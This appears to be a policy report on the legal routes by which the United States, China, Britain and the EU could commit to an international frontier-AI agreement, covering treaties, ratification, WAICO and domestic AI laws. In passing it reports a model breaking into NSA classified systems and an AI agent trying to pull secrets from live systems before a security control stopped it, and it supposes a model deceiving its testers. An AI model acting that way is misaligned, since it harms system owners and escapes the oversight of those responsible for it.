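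The episode shows that the government can stop a release under its existing powers, at least when a company cannot separate American users from foreign ones. But the law covers exports and access by foreigners, so a company with only American staff could keep training a model and use it internally.

The government's testing programme is weaker. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 set up a 30-day review of certain frontier models before release, but companies can decline to take part. The president therefore could not promise another country that every American model would be tested, though he could promise to pass on warnings from the tests that do happen, within the limits of trade secrets law.

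The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. In 2023 Joe Biden used it to require AI developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Another president could revive it, but critics doubted that the act authorised such requirements, and Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

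| Duty in an agreement | Existing American power | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips and models from other countries | Export controls | Largely |
| Report large training runs | Defense Production Act | Possibly, if courts accepted it |
| Test every frontier model before release | Order of June 2026 | No, because companies can decline |
| Cap or halt training inside the United States | None that is clear | No |
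| Admit foreign inspectors to private data centres | None that is clear | No |

An agreement to deny technology to outsiders could start quickly, while one that restrained American companies would have to wait for Congress. This sequence would look bad to the countries that already suspect the four of forming a cartel.

### Three votes in the Senate

Three arms control votes show what the Senate has asked for in the past. In each case a Democratic president needed Republican support.

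| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of vote | 24 April 1997 | 13 October 1999 | 22 December 2010 |
| For and against | 74–26 | 48–51, with one senator voting "present" | 71–26 |
| Republicans in favour | 29 | 4 | 13 |
| Main conditions or assurances | 28 conditions, including warrants for inspections that an owner refuses | Six safeguards, including readiness to leave if weapons became unreliable | No new limits on missile defence; money to modernise nuclear weapons |

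The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an AI treaty because it opens private chemical plants to inspection. Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1993 and waited more than three years for a vote. The Senate attached detailed conditions to protect companies, including one that barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Congress then passed an implementing law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If the Senate attached similar terms to an AI treaty, inspectors might be unable to take any data out of the country, and China would surely demand the same exemptions.

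The main US chemical trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay out. Frontier AI companies might likewise support a treaty that kept foreign markets open to them.

The test ban failed for reasons that would come up again in any debate on an AI agreement. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret explosions, and they feared that old warheads would become unreliable without tests. Timing also hurt the treaty, because Republican leaders held the vote within two weeks of scheduling it, even though sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking for a delay.

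New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Barack Obama won Republican support for the treaty partly by promising about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. An AI treaty might need a similar bargain, such as a promise of public money for computing or for defences against cyberattack.

A Republican president would have a better chance than a Democrat of getting an agreement through the Senate. In 1988 the Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. Republicans find it harder to accuse their own president of weakness, and most Democrats support arms control anyway.

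### The president's position

Trump has repeatedly rejected global rules. On 19 November 2026 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" had to be managed carefully. At the UN Security Council in September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected centralised international control (The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*).

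These statements leave some room for narrower agreements. On the day of his speech, Trump also called for cooperation with China on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Four days earlier the United States and nine partners, including Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, as ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. So the president will sign joint security texts with countries he chooses, but none so far limits what an American developer can build.

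At home he prefers voluntary commitments. The accord that he and six companies signed on 29 September covers Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking those controls
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results

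Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no standard way of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply while their auditors checked different things. An international duty would need a shared standard so that other governments could tell what an American audit meant.

The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, leaves room for governments to later "codify these steps into laws or regulations". A statute that did so would give the United States something definite to offer in a negotiation.

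The administration's next formal statement should come early in 2027. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 54 Senate seats and, by an early estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. The new members take office in January 2027.

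If every senator voted and all 54 Democrats supported an AI treaty, it would need 13 Republican votes, the same number New START received. An ordinary bill would need only six, because most major legislation requires 60 votes in the Senate (Hindustan Times, *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep*, 2026). The bill would pass the House without any Republican votes.

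But the president can veto the bill, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump has vowed to veto legislation from the new majority. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require 13 Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House if every member voted and no Democrat defected. Passing an AI law against his wishes would therefore be harder than passing a treaty with his support. Even an override would produce only a domestic law, because Congress cannot make him sign an agreement with China.

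It is also unclear whether Democrats would use their majority for this. Their priorities in the Hindustan Times report are health subsidies, tariffs and investigations of the administration. But control of the committees lets them summon AI executives and officials to testify, which could build support for a later bill.

Some proposals already have backing from both parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would supply much of the domestic law needed for an international testing duty. But bills not passed by 3 January lapse with the old Congress and would have to be reintroduced.

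Other members of Congress want to remove rules, and one proposal would forbid state AI laws for three years. Over 200 Republican and Democratic state legislators have asked Congress to abandon it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Laws in the states

For now, the binding American rules on frontier developers come mostly from the states. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

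These laws could help with an agreement to report accidents, because the federal government has no general rule requiring companies to disclose them. But 15 days is far too slow for a crisis channel between Washington and Beijing, and the reports go to state offices.

The states cannot make an AI treaty in the president's place, because the Constitution forbids them from making treaties. A federal statute that implemented an AI agreement would also override any conflicting state law. Banning state AI laws without a federal replacement would leave the United States with fewer enforceable duties than it has today, and so with less to offer other countries.

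### What the laboratories want

Several leading developers have asked for a way to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Future of Life Institute. Days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body with authority to slow development when needed.

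On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. The Indian Express's *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for a slower pace. In July more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking Washington to regulate AI and slow its advance.

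Some observers suspect that the largest companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Whatever their motives, these companies would have trouble acting without the government, because competitors who agree to restrict development risk breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits, so the president could help without new legislation. But such an agreement would not bind foreign companies, and any American developer could refuse to join.

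Industry support would still matter in the Senate, where it helped the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would be less persuasive if Meta, xAI or Nvidia lobbied against an agreement. All three signed the White House accord, but it contains no promise to slow down.

### The argument over a treaty

McBride and Thierer argued against AI treaties in January 2025. They say that because the United States leads in AI, a limit on development would set it back more than anyone else and give its rivals time to catch up. In their view, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments would grant. They also expect countries to cheat when their security is at stake, and say that agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

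History partly supports these objections. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. But under Reagan's 1987 missile treaty, it destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors checked. This suggests that an authoritarian state may comply when the other side can see what it does, so the objection about inspection is stronger than the one about illiberal governments. The fear that rivals will catch up is a good reason to reject a halt by the United States alone, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement that also stops China.

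Some conservatives want Trump to negotiate. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, published before Xi's September visit, urged him to seek a strong agreement with China and argued that reckless competition makes people more likely to lose control of AI. It appealed to his reputation as a dealmaker rather than to faith in global institutions. This argument fits his stated views best, since a deal between two presidents need not create an international regulator.

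Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues from national security for a much stricter measure, a worldwide ban on AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. It reports that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. That is evidence of a serious cyber danger and would support testing and security rules. But a ban depends on the claim that a more capable model would escape human control, which this evidence does not establish by itself.

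Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, say the industry's own warnings make legal efforts to regulate AI internationally urgent. Harold Hongju Koh, who was the State Department's chief lawyer under Obama, belongs to a group that has published statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 experts. The group now plans to take up AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

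Expert statements about international law need no Senate vote. The United States accepts that it is bound by customary international law, which forms from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Expert statements can clarify, for example, when a government is responsible for an AI agent that operates from its territory and attacks another country's hospitals. But no custom yet limits how large a model anyone may train, and a handful of frontier developers could be years ahead by the time one formed.

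## What would it take to bind China?

China's legislature is a much smaller obstacle to a treaty than the US Senate. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the full congress between its yearly sessions, voted to ratify an AI agreement that the foreign minister had signed on 16 July. This was an easy case, because the agreement creates the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host. A treaty that limited Chinese developers would follow the same steps, but only if China's leaders had already decided they wanted it.

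### Who negotiates and who ratifies

Under the Chinese Constitution, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties (Article 89). The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements" (Article 67), and the president carries out that decision (Article 81).

A 1990 law sets out how China makes treaties. The foreign ministry, alone or with another ministry, sends the State Council a draft text and a recommendation, and the State Council decides whether to negotiate and sign. After signature, the State Council examines the treaty again and passes it to the Standing Committee if it needs ratification. The treaties that need ratification under Article 7 include political, border and extradition treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes, and agreements whose parties have made them subject to ratification.

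| Route | Which agreements take it | AI agreements that would probably take it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification by the Standing Committee | Those listed in Article 7 | Limits on training; foreign inspections |
| Approval by the State Council | Lesser agreements that still need approval | Joint research or testing between governments |
| Signature by a ministry, then filing | Agreements within the ministry's own powers | Contact procedures for reporting incidents |

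In 2022 the State Council added more detailed rules, which require the ministry in charge to consult other relevant agencies and check the draft against existing law. For an AI treaty, those agencies would include at least the internet regulator and the industry ministry, and probably the security services.

None of these bodies has the final say. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 places foreign policy under the leadership of the Communist Party (Article 5) and gives the main decisions to a central Party body (Article 9), the foreign affairs commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Officials often hold Party and state posts at the same time. Wang Yi, who signed the WAICO agreement as foreign minister, also belongs to the Party's Political Bureau (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, is one of the Party's most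 senior leaders. His *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026) begins its review of 2025 with the Party's Central Committee, "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core".

The Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi has personally agreed with an American president. The committee does occasionally resist, but its rejection of a highway bill in April 1999 was over fuel taxes. That bill fell one vote short of the 78 it needed and passed only later that year.

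In China, leaving a treaty follows the same procedure as joining it. A Chinese commitment could last longer than an American executive agreement, since no election will bring in a president who campaigned against it. But if the leadership wants to withdraw, no court or opposition party can block it.

### How a treaty becomes Chinese law

China's Constitution does not say what rank treaties have in domestic law. Chinese courts apply some commercial treaties directly, but when a treaty requires the government to regulate an industry, China normally writes its own rules. For example, the State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee voted to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention.

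An AI treaty could work the same way. The State Council could issue a regulation that named a compute threshold, a regulator and the fines for exceeding the threshold, without waiting for the legislature, but only a statute could make unlicensed training a crime. The Chinese government also has more informal ways to make companies comply than the American government does, because it controls their licences, much of their funding and in some cases their access to chips.

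Under Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law, carrying out a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, national security or public interests. An official could later cite this rule to turn away an inspector. China would still be in breach of the treaty, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to order the official to let the inspector in.

### Rules that could carry a treaty duty

China already regulates chatbots and similar services more closely than the United States does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has registered hundreds of services. Its officials can require companies to explain a model's algorithm and the source and size of its training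 data. American regulators have no general power to do this.

The testing rules come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its 2024 document, now a national standard, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Most of the risks on the committee's list are about content, such as subversion, discrimination and false information, so a model could pass and still be dangerously good at breaking into computers.

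The 2023 measures also leave out research and any service not offered to the public in China. A developer that trained a powerful model and used it only internally would not need to register it, yet these are the models a limit on frontier training would most need to cover.

TC260 has a separate AI safety framework, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, that covers catastrophic risks such as loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security institute, claims that the framework has a special tier for systems trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP. This may be wrong, because the 2025 version grades risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Either way, the framework is guidance that companies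 have no legal duty to follow.

China has been slow to pass a more general law. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, mentions AI safety for the first time, but it only commits the state to better monitoring and regulation. Jianyun Huang, a researcher in international law at Sun Yat-sen University, wrote in July that the country had discussed a comprehensive AI law without enacting one (Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026)). Some developers have voluntarily gone further. The Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, on a framework that requires testing models for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP. Turning such a framework into binding rules would be technically easy, since China already has the regulator, the standards committee and the registration system.

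### Who would report an accident or receive inspectors?

China could report some AI accidents faster than the United States. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and other network operators have had four. California usually gives frontier developers 15 days. But China wrote these rules for hacking, data leaks and outages. They would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's network, but not a model that deceived its testers inside a laboratory.

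The reports go to the Cyberspace Administration, which would be the obvious source of information for an incident channel. It is also an office of the Communist Party, so it may be reluctant to tell a foreign government anything embarrassing. Foreign experts can more easily work with the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 as the counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. This network of universities and research institutes can compare test methods with foreign scientists, but it cannot make a company hand over a report or admit a visitor.

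No Chinese body has the job of receiving AI inspectors. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, an office in the industry ministry collects declarations from chemical plants and accompanies inspectors on their visits. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but it would need explicit exceptions to Chinese secrecy laws. The Data Security Law, for instance, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. The government would also have to drop its objection to letting outsiders examine model weights and training, an objection that Chatham House considers non-negotiable for China.

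### What China says it wants

China's public position has hardly changed since Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It wants AI to stay under human control, the United Nations to have the central role, and developing countries to have an equal right to build and use the technology. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, by which it mainly means American export controls and the alliances that support them.

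Xi repeated most of this in Shanghai in July 2026. He asked governments to take the risks more seriously and keep AI under human control, and he offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also warned against defining national security too broadly in AI and against putting one country's security above that of others.

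A four-party agreement would fit these positions badly. If the four restricted only their own developers, China could present the agreement as self-restraint by the strongest. If they also kept chips from everyone else, China would be joining the kind of group it has spent three years condemning. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, complained in November that developing countries were seriously underrepresented in AI governance. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Shanghai meeting that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China could still accept a small agreement as a first step, perhaps one open to every country and linked to the UN.

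### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That summer SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, listed 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By November the foreign ministry counted 38.

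The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have not joined. Most members are in Asia and Africa, including Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, but Russia and Brazil also belong. Malaysia's membership could matter because many of the AI chips that Chinese companies rent are there. The 37 countries on SESEC's list do not include the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore or any of the places that lead in making advanced chips outside China. SESEC cites an estimate that the members account for nearly half the world's land and population, but says most have limited technical abilities.

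Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examined the WAICO agreement article by article and concludes that it covers only civilian AI (Magliveras, 2026). WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members train people, and coordinate their rules and technical standards. He describes no duty to limit the training of AI models, report accidents or admit inspectors.

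The organisation will have a Secretariat and a Council of all its members. The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of members are present. It seeks consensus first, and if that fails, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 votes could be enough. China could therefore be outvoted, although it will have influence as the host and probably as a large contributor. Members pay on a scale based on their contributions to the Universal Postal Union, and companies and other outsiders can donate with the Council's approval.

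Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt binding principles without a new treaty. That seems doubtful, since the functions he lists concern cooperation and consensus, and a power to bind members would normally need to be stated explicitly. Huang wants a much stronger body than the one China and its partners have created. He proposes a framework convention with protocols added over time, compliance monitoring, and a facility to evaluate frontier models, all partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. His article shows that a Chinese legal scholar can argue publicly for binding international oversight.

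WAICO is not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that work to set up the organisation was continuing (Yicai, a Chinese business news service), so the agreement still needed two more. News reports call all 38 countries founding members, but most had only signed.

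WAICO stands outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), which is in some tension with China's support for the UN. Officials say WAICO will help the UN's work on AI. The government also issued a white paper on global governance in June, during the preparations for WAICO (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Magliveras mentions a suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN. WAICO could serve both purposes, since a country with 37 partners behind a proposal has more weight in the General Assembly than one acting alone.

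### What China's arms control record suggests

China has accepted intrusive inspections when they applied to everyone. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared its former weapons factories, and has since received hundreds of international inspections. This is a useful precedent for AI because the convention covers private companies as well as the state, and its inspectors answer to an international organisation in which China has a vote.

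However, the United States has said in recent reports that it cannot certify that China is complying with the convention, because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could have military uses. China rejects this. No country has ever used the convention's strongest tool, a challenge inspection at short notice, so nobody knows whether China would allow one at a military laboratory.

The *Yinhe* incident of 1993 helps explain Chinese suspicion of American claims. The United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American experts present. The search found none of the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise. An AI treaty would need some way for an accused country to clear its name, or China might see each request for an inspection as another false accusation.

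China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last announced nuclear test. In early 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. China's government sent the treaty to the legislature years ago, but the Standing Committee has never voted on it. The usual explanation is that China is waiting for the United States to ratify first. The committee took less than four months over WAICO but has taken more than a quarter of a century over the test ban. This contrast is the clearest evidence that the real hurdle in China is whether the leadership wants an agreement, rather than formal ratification.

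China has refused to limit its own nuclear weapons. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration wanted it to join the United States and Russia in a three-way agreement. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, replied in July 2020 that China would gladly take part if the Americans first cut their arsenal to its level. By one widely used estimate, China had about 600 warheads in early 2025 and the United States about 3,700. In July 2024 China also suspended its arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 contained no new arms control agreement, according to a headline in EconoTimes.

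| Agreement | What China did | Was China behind the leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified, and accepted inspections | Not an issue, since the convention bans the weapons for everyone |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed and stopped announced tests, but did not ratify | Yes, in number of past tests |
| Three-way nuclear limits | Refused to negotiate | Yes, by a wide margin in warheads |

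China seems much more willing to accept a rule that leaves everyone equal than one that preserves another country's lead. If that holds for AI, it would probably refuse a freeze on the number of chips each country has, because it is far behind the United States in compute. It might accept a ban on a certain kind of system, or equal duties to test and report. A common cap on the size of training runs would be easier for China to accept than a freeze, because the same limit would apply to both countries.

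The analogy has limits. AI can be sold to hospitals and used to write software, while nuclear warheads have no such civilian uses, so a limit on AI would cost China more economically than any of these agreements did. China also had little hope in 2020 of matching the American nuclear arsenal, whereas its best AI models are close to the American ones.

### Is Beijing's interest in AI safety sincere?

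Western scholars disagree about this. In 2024, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that worry about catastrophic risks had spread from leading Chinese scientists to parts of the political elite. The scientists include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. As evidence of the spread, Sheehan pointed to a Party plenum that July, which called for a system to oversee AI safety. GCSP finds that American and Chinese officials worry about the same dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens.

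Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley were much more pessimistic in their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They argued that the Chinese government's history of taking risks with technology and hiding disasters made an AI accident there more likely. On that view, China may make sincere promises about safety and still fail to report the first serious accident, because local officials fear punishment.

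A third group of observers sees a contest for influence. Magliveras describes WAICO as part of a race to write the world's rules for AI and says its promoters care little whether Western states join. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or only spread Chinese standards.

The question is harder to settle because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A speech about AI *anquan* may refer to losing control of an AI system, to foreign spies or to posts that criticise the Party. The government has enforced its rules on political content far more strictly than anything it has said about catastrophic risk.

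China's calls for human control of AI can be both sincere and tactical. Xi has good reason to fear a technology that might escape the Party's control, and he also gains from appearing more responsible than an American president who rejects global rules. While the calls remain general, they don't require China to give anything up. China has not yet adopted a binding rule that would make Alibaba or DeepSeek delay a model because it was too dangerous, at the risk of falling further behind the Americans. Such a rule would be better evidence of sincerity.

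## What would it take to bind the United Kingdom and the European Union?

The British government could join an AI treaty within weeks but has few legal powers over the companies that build frontier models. The European Union has more of those powers but usually takes years to join a treaty.

### How Britain joins a treaty

British ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers they exercise in the monarch's name. Parliament does not have to approve a treaty, but it can object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, before ratifying a treaty the government must show it to Parliament and wait 21 sitting days (days when both Houses sit). This usually takes five or six weeks, though the summer and autumn breaks can stretch it to more than three months.

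If neither House votes against the treaty in that time, the government may ratify it. If the House of Commons objects, ministers must explain why they still want to ratify, then wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can object again each time, so it can block a treaty indefinitely. The House of Lords can only make ministers explain why they still want to ratify. In January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later. The Commons has apparently never used its power to block a treaty, and because the government controls most of the Commons timetable, MPs may not get a debate.

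The government could move faster in an emergency, because the act lets a minister skip the wait in exceptional cases. The act also does not cover treaties that take effect on signature alone, so if the four chose such a treaty, Britain could have international obligations the day it signed.

Those obligations would not change British law. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2017, in a case about Brexit, that ministers cannot use a treaty to change domestic law, since that would let them legislate without Parliament. The government therefore normally has Parliament pass any necessary act before it ratifies a treaty. For the nuclear test ban, Parliament passed an act in March 1998 that made test explosions a crime and gave international inspectors the right to enter British sites. Britain ratified the treaty the following month.

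A government with a majority in the Commons can expect to pass such a law, which an American president often cannot. On a Saturday in April 2025, Parliament took a single day to pass an act that let ministers take control of steelworks belonging to a Chinese company. A law on frontier AI would be more complicated, but the steel act shows that Parliament can intervene quickly in a private business when the government insists.

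### The bill that Britain has not introduced

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bind the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That December, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) advised on what the bill should contain. The government then repeatedly postponed its consultation. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that ministers wanted the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have excluded systems such as ChatGPT.

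The UK government had still not introduced an AI bill in early December 2026. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, with duties matched to each system's risks. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that international principles should come before a national law, and gave no timetable for a bill.

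Some politicians oppose a single regulator. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, said in a Lords debate in June that existing regulators should apply common principles and weigh them against their duties to promote growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That could work for AI in hospitals or banks, where a regulator already knows the industry, but no British regulator is responsible for supervising how a company trains a frontier model.

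The most detailed proposal comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to see a model before release or to stop a company from deploying it. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that a new regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control. With those powers, Britain could carry out most of the duties proposed for an AI treaty, at least for work done in Britain.

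Burnham would have Britain wait for an international agreement on principles before legislating. If those principles turn out to be voluntary, Britain could reach an agreement and still have no law, because a political declaration, unlike a treaty, would not oblige the government to pass one.

### A narrower law on cyber security

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in Parliament, may give the government some power over AI developers. It updates the rules for essential services such as energy and water. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment on AI, and people who have read it disagree about how far it goes.

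Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the bill would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refused. In her reading, a foreign developer could count as a critical supplier if, say, a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much smaller power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to reply in writing.

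The narrower reading is closer to the government's stated aim of learning how AI incidents happen and preventing repeats. But ministers still have to consult industry and write detailed regulations, so they have not settled how broad the power will be.

Miller also points out that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. His own company found that one of its AI agents had tried to fetch secrets from its live systems before a security control stopped it. Nothing was stolen, so there was no incident to investigate. A treaty on reporting accidents that copied this approach would miss many useful warnings.

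The bill could also make it harder to share information with China. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government plans to restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If that restriction covers reports on AI incidents, Britain would need an exception to share them with China under a treaty.

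### What the AI Security Institute can promise

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models, but the institute is not a regulator. The MPs' report warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access to models before release or disclose incidents, and that nobody has to act if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

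Money is less of a problem. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the institute's annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets around $10 million. The autumn Budget gave it another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The same Budget set up a biosecurity programme that will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives British scientists valuable tools, but it makes a public safety programme depend on companies whose models the government may want to restrict.

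The US government can also affect the institute's access to models. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute began testing the latest models in October after work with developers and the US government. An export order like the one Anthropic received in June could stop British tests even if the developer wanted them to continue.

Britain could therefore promise in a treaty to test the models that companies chose to submit, but not all models. Parliament could remove that limit for Google DeepMind in London by passing a law. For developers abroad, Caputo and colleagues propose that Britain should normally accept safety checks by trustworthy foreign regulators, and keep an emergency power over companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. This would suit an agreement among the four,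 since each government could check its own developers, but it would work less well if Britain did not trust the checks in China or the United States.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union are all G20 members. The government's outline of the compact, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and development that benefits the public. Burnham has also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the institute's help.

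Burnham has not described the compact as a treaty. In September he praised how small G20 working groups responded to the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Those groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice at home. Much of the banking regulation that followed was strict, but it was binding because countries passed laws, which the G20 could not force them to do.

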